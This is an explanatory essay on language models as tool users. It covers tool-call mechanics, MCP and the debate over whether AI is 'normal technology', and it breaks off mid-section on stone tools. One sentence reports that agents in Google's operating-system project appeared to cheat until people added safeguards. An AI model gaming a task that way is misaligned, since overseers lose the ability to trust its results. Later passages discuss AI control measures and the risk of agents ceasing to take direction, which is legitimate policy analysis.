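# Are language models competent tool users, and does tool use still set humans apart?

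## What counts as using a tool, and how a language model does it

Tool use means employing something outside one's own body to reach a goal. Scholars long thought only humans did this, but biologists have since watched chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, crows shape hooks, and dolphins forage with sponges over their snouts. Still, Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Impacted Bones* that less than one percent of species use tools. In their view, humans still differ from other tool users in how consistently they build tools and how much they need them to survive.

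Language models have reopened the question of whether tool use sets humans apart. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers now connect these models to search engines, calculators and command lines, and the models write the requests that run those programs. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that people owe their power over their environment to tools, and that they will stay ahead of AI because AI is another tool for people to use. Critics reply that AI systems now use tools themselves. Some developmental psychologists are unimpressed by this tool use because, they say, models pass on tools that humans invented and invent none of their own.

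These people can easily talk past one another because "using a tool" has no agreed meaning, even among the biologists who have argued about it for half a century.

### Sticks, hooks and sponges

Most biologists have worked from a definition of tool use that the primatologist Benjamin Beck gave in 1980. An animal uses a tool when it uses a loose object from its surroundings to change the form, position or condition of another object, another animal or its own body more efficiently. The animal must hold or carry the tool during or just before use, and must itself be responsible for orienting it properly. By this definition, a chimpanzee fishing for termites with a stick is using a tool, but a rat pressing a lever for food is not, because the lever is attached to the box.

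St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, tested Beck's wording on awkward cases. A bird that lowers a loose hook into a tube and pulls up a small bucket of food is using a tool. But if the hook is on a string anchored to the tube's rim, and the bird swings it to catch the bucket's handle and gets the same food, this isn't tool use under Beck's wording, because the string is attached to something. That seems wrong. It also seems wrong that a chimpanzee is using a tool when it finds a hat and puts it on, but this counts under Beck's wording because the animal has changed its own "condition".

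Robert Shumaker and colleagues, including Beck, revised the definition in 2011. They allowed attached objects to count as tools if the animal can manipulate them, and required the animal to manipulate the tool directly. Their book is still the field's main catalogue, and sorts tool behaviour into 22 modes such as throwing, pounding and reaching. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* points out that the book deliberately leaves cognition aside. An animal can therefore meet the definition without understanding why the tool works.

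St. Amant and Horton define tool use differently, as control over an external object that the user can freely manipulate, with the goal of either changing the physical properties of a target through a dynamic mechanical interaction or mediating the flow of information between the user and its surroundings (or other organisms). The second goal covers cases like the gorilla that waded into a pool and probed the depth with a stick. It changed nothing, but it was plainly using the stick as a tool. Including goals in the definition also covers failed attempts, such as when a vulture drops a stone at an egg and misses. But goals are hard to observe. Some wasps pound the earth around their nests with pebbles, and St. Amant later asked, in a post for Oxford University Press, whether wasps have goals.

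In all these definitions, a user acts on a target by means of a third thing, a structure that Dani and Ramsey (2025) set out in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*. A rock that a climber grips is not a tool, because the climber isn't using it to act on something else. Researchers disagree about the rest of the definition, and some now think the category is too broad to be worth keeping. They argue that knowing an animal uses tools tells a scientist very little else about it.

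The best evidence Dani and Ramsey give for this complaint is an experiment on finches. Teschke and colleagues (2011) compared woodpecker finches that use tools with others of the same species that don't, and with a related species that uses no tools. They gave all three groups a set of problems, some of which resembled the finches' natural tool tasks, and expected the tool users to learn faster. The tool users did no better than the rest on the physical problems, and did better on just one test of general learning. One study of finches can't settle the matter, and Dani and Ramsey cite others that do link tool use to higher cognition, but this one does make tool use a bad basis for inferring that an animal is clever.

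Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam proposed a narrower replacement in 2018, which they called tooling. An animal is tooling when it deliberately grasps an object, so that body and object become one system, and uses that system to produce a mechanical effect on a target. Researchers can measure how body and object combine. A hand holding a screwdriver gains a new movement, the rest of the arm has to reorganise around it, and the user comes to feel the screw through the tip of the tool. A serious drawback is that the definition excludes throwing, because the thrower lets go of the object, and the gorilla's use of a stick, because the gorilla was after information rather than a mechanical effect.

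Dani and Ramsey would keep the broad category but divide tooling into four types, according to whether the user holds on to the tool or releases it and whether the tool works mechanically or by changing the flow of information. A vulture's stone is released and mechanical, the gorilla's stick is retained and informational, and the branches a chimpanzee throws in a threat display are released and informational. They expect generalisations to hold better within each type than across all four, which is reasonable, but they offer no new data to support it. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*, a brain-imaging paper, quotes Beck on his 15 years of trying to define tool use: "I'm unhappy to report that I have not been totally successful."

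### From objects to programs

The standard starting point for language models is the survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which adapts Shumaker's definition to software. The survey defines a tool as a function of a computer program that runs outside the model. A function takes an input and returns an output, as a calculator does. The model uses the tool by generating the call and its inputs.

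A fair amount of the definition still applies to language models. The tool is still external to its user, and there are still three parts, with the model as user, the program as tool and perhaps a website or a database as target. Wang and colleagues sort tools by what they do, and two of their groups match St. Amant and Horton's two goals surprisingly well. Perception tools fetch information, such as the current time, and action tools change something, for instance by publishing a post. Their remaining group, computation, has no obvious counterpart among simple tools such as sticks and stones. A calculator, for example, takes over work that the model does badly, without changing the world or reporting on it.

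A language model uses tools without a body. It has no grip and can't feel the far end of the tool; it only sends and receives text. It matters more for judging skill that the model doesn't have to discover what a tool is good for, because somebody has already worked that out and written down the program's purpose and inputs. A chimpanzee has to find out that a twig will fit a hole. This means discovering the twig's affordances, the actions that its physical properties make possible.

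On a strict reading of Shumaker's definition, a language model that runs a program may not be using a tool. The model never holds or directly manipulates the program. It sends a signal to machinery that other people built, much like the rat pressing its lever. But as Dani and Ramsey note, the strict reading also counts hunting with a spear or a bow as tool use while putting hunting with a rifle in the same class as nest-building, because the shooter does not directly manipulate the bullet. Such a definition excludes much of what makes human technology powerful. For a question about power, control over the result is the better test, and models can have that control.

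### One tool call, step by step

Without tools, a model can only give advice. It can list the steps (open the calendar, find the document, send the email), but the user has to carry them out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this as "you become its hands". With tool calls, the model can have software carry out those steps instead.

The context is all the text the model takes as input when it produces its next words. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which fills the context and acts on what the model writes.

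Take a user who asks whether to carry an umbrella in Pittsburgh. The harness offers one tool, a weather service. Before the model produces anything, the harness places a description of the tool in the context, next to the user's question:

```
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one city.",
  "input_schema": {
    "properties": {"city_name": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["city_name"]
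  }
}
```

The description gives a name, a line of plain English and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs with their types. The model has no other knowledge of this particular service. It now continues the text, and because the question depends on today's weather, a capable model writes a call:

```
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_1",
 "name": "get_weather", "input": {"city_name": "Pittsburgh"}}
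```

The call is only text until the harness acts on it. The harness detects the format, runs any checks its designers have built in, such as asking the user for permission, and sends the request to the weather service. The service returns something like "rain, 11 degrees". The harness adds this result to the context, with the call's identifier to link it to the request, and runs the model again on the longer text.

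The context now contains the answer, so the model writes a sentence telling the user to take the umbrella. The loop ends because the model has made no further call. If the model had misspelt the city, the service would have returned an error message, the harness would have added it to the context, and the model could have tried again. An agent is the same loop with more tools and many more turns. It runs until the model stops writing calls or the harness reaches a step limit.

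The model picks the tool and supplies the inputs. The harness handles every interaction with the outside world, and people decide what it will run.

### A common plug

The weather example has one application and one tool. In practice, developers want many applications to reach many tools, and until late 2024 they mostly had to build each connection by hand. Three applications and three tools meant nine custom connections. That November, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing tools to models and for letting models call them. Under MCP, each application and each tool needs only one connection, so the total falls from nine to six. With a hundred of each, it falls from ten thousand to two hundred.

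*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) describes the protocol's parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. Inside it, a client connects to servers, each of which offers tools from one source, such as a company's calendar or a code repository. Servers can also supply read-only documents and ready-made instructions. The client sends a server the request "tools/list" and gets back descriptions much like the weather one above. When the model writes a call, the client passes it on as "tools/call". Nobody has to retrain the model when a new server is added, because all the information it needs about the tools arrives as text.

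The version of the standard released on 28 July made major changes. It removed the opening handshake between client and server, along with the session they kept open (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries all the information the server needs to answer it. If a server needs to keep information between calls, its tool can issue an identifier, which the model passes back as an input in the next call. The maintainers say this works better than keeping the information hidden in the connection, because the model has the identifier in its context and can pass it from one tool to another. This also means the model has to keep track of the identifier. A server can also interrupt a call, for example to have the user confirm before it deletes data.

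According to the same notes, the main MCP software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Automated systems make an unknown share of these, so the figure is a better measure of how widely developers have adopted the standard than of how often models use it.

### Writing a program instead

A model can call tools one at a time, as above, or write a short program that calls several. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* illustrates the advantage of writing a program with an example. A manager asks which team members overspent their travel budget in the third quarter. One tool lists the team, another returns a person's expenses, and a third gives the budget for each job level.

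Called one at a time, these tools swamp the context. For a team of twenty the model needs twenty expense calls, each returning 50 to 100 items, and then has to add up over 2,000 flights, hotels and meals by reading them. Alternatively it can write something like this:

```
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
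    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over.append(person["name"])
print(over)
```

The harness runs the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little harm. The script makes the calls and does the arithmetic. Only the output of its last line, two or three names, enters the model's context.

Anthropic reports that this method cut the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processed on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297. Tool descriptions also use tokens. The descriptions of 58 tools on five ordinary servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. One remedy is a search tool that lets the model find only the descriptions it needs. Another, described in Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, is to present the tools as files that the model opens when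 needed. In the company's worked example, this cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. These figures come from a company advertising its own product, and the last one describes a single favourable case.

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) provide some outside evidence in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*. They tested both designs with several GPT models on tasks from ten MCP servers. Agents that wrote programs usually needed one turn, while those that called tools directly often needed dozens. The program-writing agents also used fewer tokens and less time on average, and the quality of the work was about the same. On some tasks that spanned three servers, the programs did worse, typically because the model had left out a branch that it needed. An agent working step by step can change course after an unexpected result, but a model writing a program has to anticipate that result,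 and must write a new program if the first one fails.

So code suits jobs whose steps are known in advance, like the travel budgets, and direct calls suit open-ended ones, such as gathering and judging sources for a summary. Some programmers skip the special protocol altogether. The developer Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, a blog note on Anthropic's post of the same name, wrote that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents and finds command-line programs and code libraries more effective. A command line counts as one tool, but a model can use it to reach nearly everything on the computer, so the number of tools a model has is a poor guide to what it can do with them.

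### How models learn to call tools

Although developers train models to use tools, some of the skill needs no special training. A good general model will often imitate sample calls if its context includes a few of them and a description of the tool.

In 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues built Toolformer, an influential early case. Their model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text. The researchers ran those calls, kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. The trained model could pause mid-sentence, call a tool, and continue with the result in place. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, "It is", followed by a call to a weather service, becomes "It is sunny". Other groups trained models on examples written by people or produced by a larger model.

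In all of these methods, the model learns from demonstrations. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also describes learning from feedback, which developers now rely on heavily in the form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a whole task in a working harness, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic check scores the outcome, perhaps by running the program's tests, and training then makes the sequences of calls that scored well more likely. Demonstrations mostly teach a model what a correct call looks like, but practice on whole tasks can also teach it what to do after a call goes wrong, because it encounters its own mistakes during training.

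Models therefore practice mostly on tasks whose results a computer can check. Skill with code and databases does not guarantee skill with tools whose results are harder to score.

### What "competent" can mean

Qin and colleagues pass on a scale from psychology that divides human tool use into three modes. People use a covered walkway in the rain without a thought. They learn to drive a car by practice. Free tool use, such as cooking a new dish, also requires understanding the tools and choosing the right one for the occasion, and the psychologists behind the scale think it depends on technical reasoning, working out from physical properties what an object or mechanism will do. The scale is useful but too coarse for arguments about AI, where "competent tool user" can refer to at least five abilities:

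1. Choosing a tool, or choosing none. Models summarise and translate well unaided, as Wang and colleagues observe, and a call there may only waste time. With many tools on offer the danger is a near miss: Anthropic gives the example of one tool that notifies a user and another, almost identically named, that notifies a whole channel.
2. Operating it, which for a model means supplying the right inputs. A schema may say that a date is a piece of text without saying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. Wrong tools and wrong inputs are the commonest failures that the company sees.
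3. Chaining tools and recovering from errors. The output of one call becomes the input of another, and something in the chain will sooner or later break.
4. Making tools. The travel-budget script is a borderline case. If the model throws it away, it was just a way of chaining calls. If the agent saves it as a function for the next quarter, as Anthropic describes agents doing, it has made a tool.
5. Inventing or improving tools that others then use. This takes more than a saved script, because other people or other agents have to find the thing worth adopting. Human technology accumulates this way, each generation starting from tools that no single person could have devised.

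Research on animals gives some reason to distinguish making tools from using them. St. Amant and Horton class making a tool as preparation, as when a carpenter wraps sandpaper around a block before sanding. Skill at using tools is also weak evidence of skill at making them, since a model can call a weather service without error and never have built anything.

The same goes for people. Nearly everyone can use a phone, very few could make one, and hardly anyone will invent a tool that strangers take up, yet we don't conclude that most people are incompetent with tools. A critic who demands invention from a language model is setting a standard that most individual people never meet, even though humanity meets it collectively.

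## The claim that tools keep humans ahead, and the reply that AI uses tools too

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about humanity collectively, so the fact that hardly anyone could build a phone doesn't affect it. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be transformative too. They see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they object to treating it almost as a separate species.

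They say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they don't list premises. But the second part of the essay contains an argument about tools and power. Numbering its steps helps because its critics attack different ones.

### The argument in six steps

1. What matters about AI is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence.
2. People owe their power to technology. Their biology has barely changed since prehistoric times, while their power has grown enormously.
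3. AI is another technology, so when AI improves, the people using it become more capable too.
4. People can benefit in this way because of a special ability "to use tools and to subsume other intelligences into our own".
5. Few real-world tasks are like chess, where human slowness leaves a person with almost nothing to add to the machine.
6. Therefore AI isn't, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help.

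A lot depends on step 6. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, controlling it is far easier than confining a superior mind.

They compare power instead of intelligence because they think nobody can define intelligence well enough to compare species by it, let alone measure it on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, also criticises the usual progression from narrow AI, which does a fixed set of tasks, through roughly human-level AI to a superintelligence that outperforms people in practically every domain. Comparing power avoids this problem, but being able to change one's environment is different from getting one's way when somebody else wants to change it differently. People who worry about AI mostly worry about such conflicts.

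The evidence for step 2 compares humans across time. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate, and Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to call them "superintelligent" next to people who had no technology. This is a good reason to think that biology isn't what limits people today, but it doesn't show how much biology contributes, because the two groups have nearly the same biology. Something allowed humans, but not chimpanzees, to build up technology, and we can't identify it by comparing humans with other humans.

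"Subsume" in step 4 is the vaguest word in the argument, and the essay doesn't define it. The closest it comes to an example is a nuclear reactor. Controlling one takes faster reactions than people have, so engineers build narrow automated systems for the fast parts, and people stay in charge of the whole plant. The operators can't do what these systems do, so they subsume the systems' ability only in the sense that they use the output for their own plan and can step in.

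### How the argument has changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human intelligence is special because of "our (contingent) mastery of our tools including AI". By calling this mastery contingent, they conceded that it could end. They also accepted that advances in AI can improve both a person working with AI and AI working alone, and nothing in their argument guarantees that the person will gain as much.

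In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". They mean the thesis that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, and that the long process from a new capability to its effects gives people many chances to intervene. Readers can easily mistake the remark for a concession about step 6, which critics call circular for a different reason.

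Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, restated the argument as a race between people with AI and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can ensure they win, as long as they don't let AI act alone in ways that threaten their control, and he calls the result "co-superintelligence". He compares future office work to operating a crane, where the machine does the heavy lifting and the person runs it.

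This is a better claim than the original. The 2025 wording left no useful sense in which AI could be ahead, so it's hard to see what would have counted against it. The new claim describes a race, which humans could lose. Narayanan even allows that winning might become impossible in some distant future, and he says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. The argument is now partly a forecast, which people can check, and partly advice about what to build.

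### AI as a user of tools

The most direct reply is that AI uses tools too. The blogger oliviahelens makes this point briefly in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) and adds that AIs will be able to absorb other intelligences more literally than a person can. In the blogger's view, this has already happened once, because developers trained AI on the products of human intelligence.

This objection targets step 4, but it is strongest when combined with step 2. If technology is the source of power, then anything that can use technology well should gain power from it, whether or not it's human. A language model that searches the web, runs code and edits files is modifying its environment with tools. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people got ahead this way, so their argument also explains how AI could catch up. The more important tools are, the less reassuring it is that people have them, because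 AI now has many of the same ones.

Models can also absorb other intelligences more fully than people can. A person who consults an expert gets a conversation and perhaps a report, while a model can call another model as a tool, give it part of a job, and take its whole output into its own context. In May 2026 Google claimed that a few dozen agents, with one handing out work to others, had built an operating system for $916.92.

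In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which now shares the essay's name, Kapoor and Narayanan examined this claim with three colleagues and found several problems. The "single prompt" behind the project was many thousands of lines long, and Google didn't say what it counted as human intervention. Simple operating systems are common student projects, but Google didn't report checking whether the agents had copied one, and it released neither the code nor the logs. Still, the reviewers concluded that the experiment adds to the growing evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help. So Kapoor and Narayanan don't deny that AI uses tools or that it can coordinate other AIs.

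Defenders of the claim can reply that something can be both a tool and a tool user, as an electrician uses a drill but still works for somebody. In Google's project, the agents used the programming tools and people used the agents. People decided that an operating system was worth building and wrote the enormous prompt. When the agents in an earlier run appeared to cheat, people added safeguards and ran the task again. This is a decent answer, but step 4 still needs revising, because using tools and absorbing other intelligences can no longer be what makes people special. If people stay ahead, it will be because they direct the agents, and the agents might stop taking direction, just as an electrician can quit and start a rival firm.

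Researchers could gather useful evidence by giving a person and an agent the same tools and the same job, or by measuring how much human direction an agent needs as its tasks get longer. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an online discussion, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a sensible test because such an assistant would choose and operate tools without a team of engineers fitting it to each task. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that fitting to remain a large part of the work.

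oliviahelens goes after step 2 as well, by asking how people developed technology if not through intelligence. There's an obvious comeback, which is that the most powerful people in the world aren't the smartest. The blogger's answer is that powerful people can't do much to raise their own intelligence, so they hire physicists. Intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because a person also needs courage and goals. A computer has no need of courage, people will give it goals, and it can hire both people and other AIs.

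The answer is clever, but it also partly supports the other side. If a president can direct physicists without understanding physics, perhaps people can direct AI without matching it. But the physicists mostly accept the president's authority and live under the same laws. Whether AI would stay under direction in the same way is a question about control, and nobody can answer it by pointing out that intelligence is useful.

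### A comparison that AI cannot win

The blogger also objects that step 6 is approximately true by construction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with a human paired with that same AI. Any improvement in the AI therefore also improves the pair, which the two writers credit to the human.

Step 6 would hold even if human ability had become worthless. Suppose an AI can solve 60 problems out of 100 and a person can solve 50. If the person copies the AI's answers, the pair scores 60. If the AI then improves until it can solve 99 and the person keeps copying, the pair scores 99. The AI never does better than the person working with its help, even though the person contributes nothing.

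Something close to this has happened in Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, while a DeepMind employee placed the stones where the program recommended. Nyholm (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether this employee had in effect gained the ability to play Go better than Lee, and whether this was human enhancement. If we treat the person and the AI as one unit, the answer seems to be yes, but it would be very odd to congratulate the employee.

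The objection needs one correction, because people don't defer perfectly. They sometimes override an AI that was right, and the team can then do worse than the AI would have done alone. So step 6 is guaranteed only for a person who knows when to defer. For everyone else, it's a factual claim that experiments can test, which makes it less empty than oliviahelens suggests but also means it could be false.

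The two sides can interpret the same advance in protein science differently. The blogger points out that attempts to predict protein structures had stalled at around 40% accuracy before AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, reached about 90%. The example is aimed at step 5, since speed wasn't the obstacle. But biologists were already using computer programs for this job, and AlphaFold is a program that biologists run. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people got a better tool, while their critic says that a machine passed people. A fair test would have to specify in advance what the person has to contribute, then check what happens to the result without that person.

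Recasting the argument as a race partly answers the objection. The comparison is then between two real alternatives, organising work around people who use AI and letting AI systems run things alone, and either could come out ahead.

### The person on the train

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) mostly disputes step 1, particularly the idea that intelligence is too ill-defined for anyone to say that AI has more of it. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people.

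The reply draws on a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which parodies the standard objections to superintelligence by using them to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They object that size, like intelligence, isn't well defined, and ask whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight. They also ask whether a person standing on top of a train is, in some sense, larger than the train. This last question parodies step 6, with the train as the AI and the person on its roof as the human who counts the AI's abilities as their own.

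These puzzles about definition matter only when two things are close. They don't make anyone doubt that a jumbo jet is larger than a human, and the AI Futures Project says the same goes for intelligence. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone trying to predict what Mozart and tree shrews will do needs to know that.

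This seems right. A concept can have many dimensions and unclear boundaries and still support some very clear comparisons. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't need to say that the comparison is meaningless. They could grant that AI will be far more intelligent than any person and insist that power is what matters. A train driver is much smaller than the train and still decides when it stops. The crane operator in Narayanan's keynote is in the same position. These examples don't settle the argument for either side, though, because trains and cranes don't have plans, and the argument is about machines that might. The AI Futures Project isn't sure how much the definition of intelligence matters, since Narayanan and Kapoor do go on to discuss dangerously capable AI.

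The group's more serious argument against step 5 is that in every field, people have hailed some genius as the limit of what is possible, and then somebody better has come along, often with better tools. The group therefore sees no reason to put the limit at the level of the best people today. It compares doing so to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and deciding that nothing in the universe can go faster. Humans evolved on the African savanna under no pressure to become the best possible forecasters, and forecasting is one of the skills in which Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people.

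*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that this misses their point. They had already rejected the idea that biology sets the limit, and they agree that people forecast better with more data and better training. The remaining dispute is fairly narrow. Both sides agree that better tools will keep raising performance, but they disagree about whether the best results will continue to need a person. It would count heavily against step 5 if AI alone did as well as skilled people using AI on many tasks, especially if speed didn't explain the result.

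### Where the two sides part

All of these people think the question goes beyond whether AI can use a tool. In November 2025 both camps signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the *AI 2027* camp says it expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress speeding up once AIs automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual, year-on-year growth that earlier technologies brought. Four disagreements lie behind these forecasts.

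Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI systems often have a capability long before anyone can rely on it, as with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan reported measurements of models that three leading companies had released over roughly 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. To explain the difference, he describes an agent that is 70% accurate. A company can use the agent if it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, but it's close to useless without supervision if it fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the gap between capability and reliability to last. It argues that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the decades that cars needed reflect how inefficiently today's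 AI learns, which could improve. Narayanan's figures are better evidence about the present than this analogy, but they provide little evidence about how long the gap will last.

The disagreement over tool-making follows from step 2. If power comes from technology, it matters who makes it, and the most important tool an AI could make is a better AI. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to start improving itself in this way within two to ten years, and called this the biggest disagreement between the camps. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but expects the gains to come first in areas such as speed and efficiency, where a computer can check the result. He thinks AI is far behind people in creativity, though he describes his explanations for this as hypotheses. He also says that many obstacles are outside the laboratory. For example, a new medical treatment may need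 10 to 15 years of trials, however quickly someone designs it. In a footnote to their guide, he and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

They also disagree about why the team needs a human. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that a person can answer for. He says writing code was perhaps a third of the work and is the only part that AI is shrinking. His critics expect AI to take over the rest as well. Their replies tend not to separate two things a person might contribute. A person might improve the result, which researchers can measure by comparing results with and without the person. A person might also decide the purpose of the work and take responsibility for it. A crane operator, for example, is useful despite adding no lifting force. So an experiment could show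 that people no longer improve AI's answers without showing that they should stop deciding what the AI works on.

The disagreement with the most at stake is about control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain from growing capability to AI gaining power to people losing control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they put their hopes in alignment, which means getting the system's aims to match human ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather break the chain earlier by keeping capable systems from gaining power. Their methods include giving a system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, auditing it, and building circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. For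 a language model, much of this would happen in the harness. They have since written that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the person would start approving actions without checking them, or that a less careful competitor would win. Their critics think the same pressures will weaken the other safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that organisations will make a system prove itself on minor jobs before they trust it with major ones. The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users set the pace, and oliviahelens says that AI already has access to consequential decisions, citing its wide use by the US armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so this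 example doesn't refute their claims, but it is a very large omission from an argument about who holds power.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, if only because they gain time. It doubts that they would work against something much more capable, and compares them to ordinary computer security. A good password will stop a common criminal but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Organisations facing such opponents also have to make sure that their own agents are loyal, which corresponds to alignment in the analogy. In July 2026 the group went further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing down research and forcing AI companies to be more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Two months earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had argued for strengthening society's defences and against extraordinary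 government restrictions on AI companies. They granted that, although organisations adopt new capabilities slowly, an attacker can misuse one without that delay.

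## The view that models pass on human tools but do not invent them

Some developmental psychologists think both sides of that argument are wrong to see a language model as something that might come to act for itself. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, call models "cultural technologies" that pass on what people have already worked out, like writing, print, libraries, the internet and even language itself. On this view, asking whether ChatGPT is good with tools is a bit like asking whether a library is a good carpenter. A carpenter may learn a lot from a library's books on joinery, but somebody had to work out how to make a joint before anyone could write it down.

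The three psychologists still think language models could change society as much as printing, which they credit with helping to bring about the Protestant Reformation. But if they are right that models do not invent tools, people remain the only source of new ones. AI could then use everything humans have invented without being able to repeat the process by which humans became powerful.

### Copying and finding out

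A child who watches an adult tap a box before opening it will often tap the box too, even if the tapping does nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation. It's an efficient way to learn a complicated skill, but the child doesn't learn which steps matter and so can't adapt the procedure when circumstances change. Yiu and colleagues count overimitation as transmission, which aims to copy something faithfully whether or not it is true.

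They contrast transmission with perception, causal inference and theory building, which aim at truth. In these, the learner has to work out what the world is like from limited data, and new data can show that the learner was wrong. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Gopnik describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado and turns it over, and seems less interested in eating it than in what a spoon can do to it. Gopnik thinks young children experiment like this all the time, and that their experiments are more systematic than they look. Yiu, Gopnik and others later reported in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) that children and adults are both sensitive to how much control they have when they choose what to try.

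Yiu and colleagues argue that language models only pass on what humans have already produced. The models learn to continue human text, and nothing in their training is designed to make them check that text against the world. The psychologists also object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word implies that the model can otherwise tell true from false.

Yiu and colleagues apply this contrast to skills by distinguishing imitation from innovation. Imitation can produce something new, within limits. Someone who has used a two-foot ladder to reach a shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation goes further, as when someone without a compass draws a circle by tracing the bottom of a teapot. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass than a teapot is, but the teapot has the right shape, and the models they tested in 2023 chose such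 objects less often than children did. They describe imitation as interpolation, which stays within what is already known, and innovation as extrapolation beyond it. The line is hard to draw in practice, since a taller ladder could itself be beyond anything the person has seen, and they admit that it's often difficult to tell which process produced a given answer.

Gopnik has kept to this position since. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also compare models to markets and bureaucracies. A model summarises what many people have written, much as a price summarises what many buyers and sellers know. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't seek the truth, since brains do.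 But they think current systems are very far from doing so, and that more data and computing power won't turn a large model into an intelligent agent. A follow-up, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to treat these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

*What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, July 2026) uses three stories to explain what AI still can't do. In one, the folk tale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers end up supplying all the ingredients. The story suits her argument because people supply the text that models learn from, the ratings that refine their answers, and the prompts.

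### What a stone tool demands

Yiu and colleagues give tool-making as one of their main examples of imitation and innovation working together. They mention *Homo habilis*, the "handy man", an early human species named for its supposed skill with stone tools. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, older than any known member of our genus.

Making even a simple flake is harder than it sounds. The maker holds one stone, the core, and uses another to strike it near an edge where two faces meet at less than a right angle. If the angle is too wide or the blow lands too far from the edge, usually nothing useful comes off. Each flake changes the core's shape, so the maker has to find a new place to strike.

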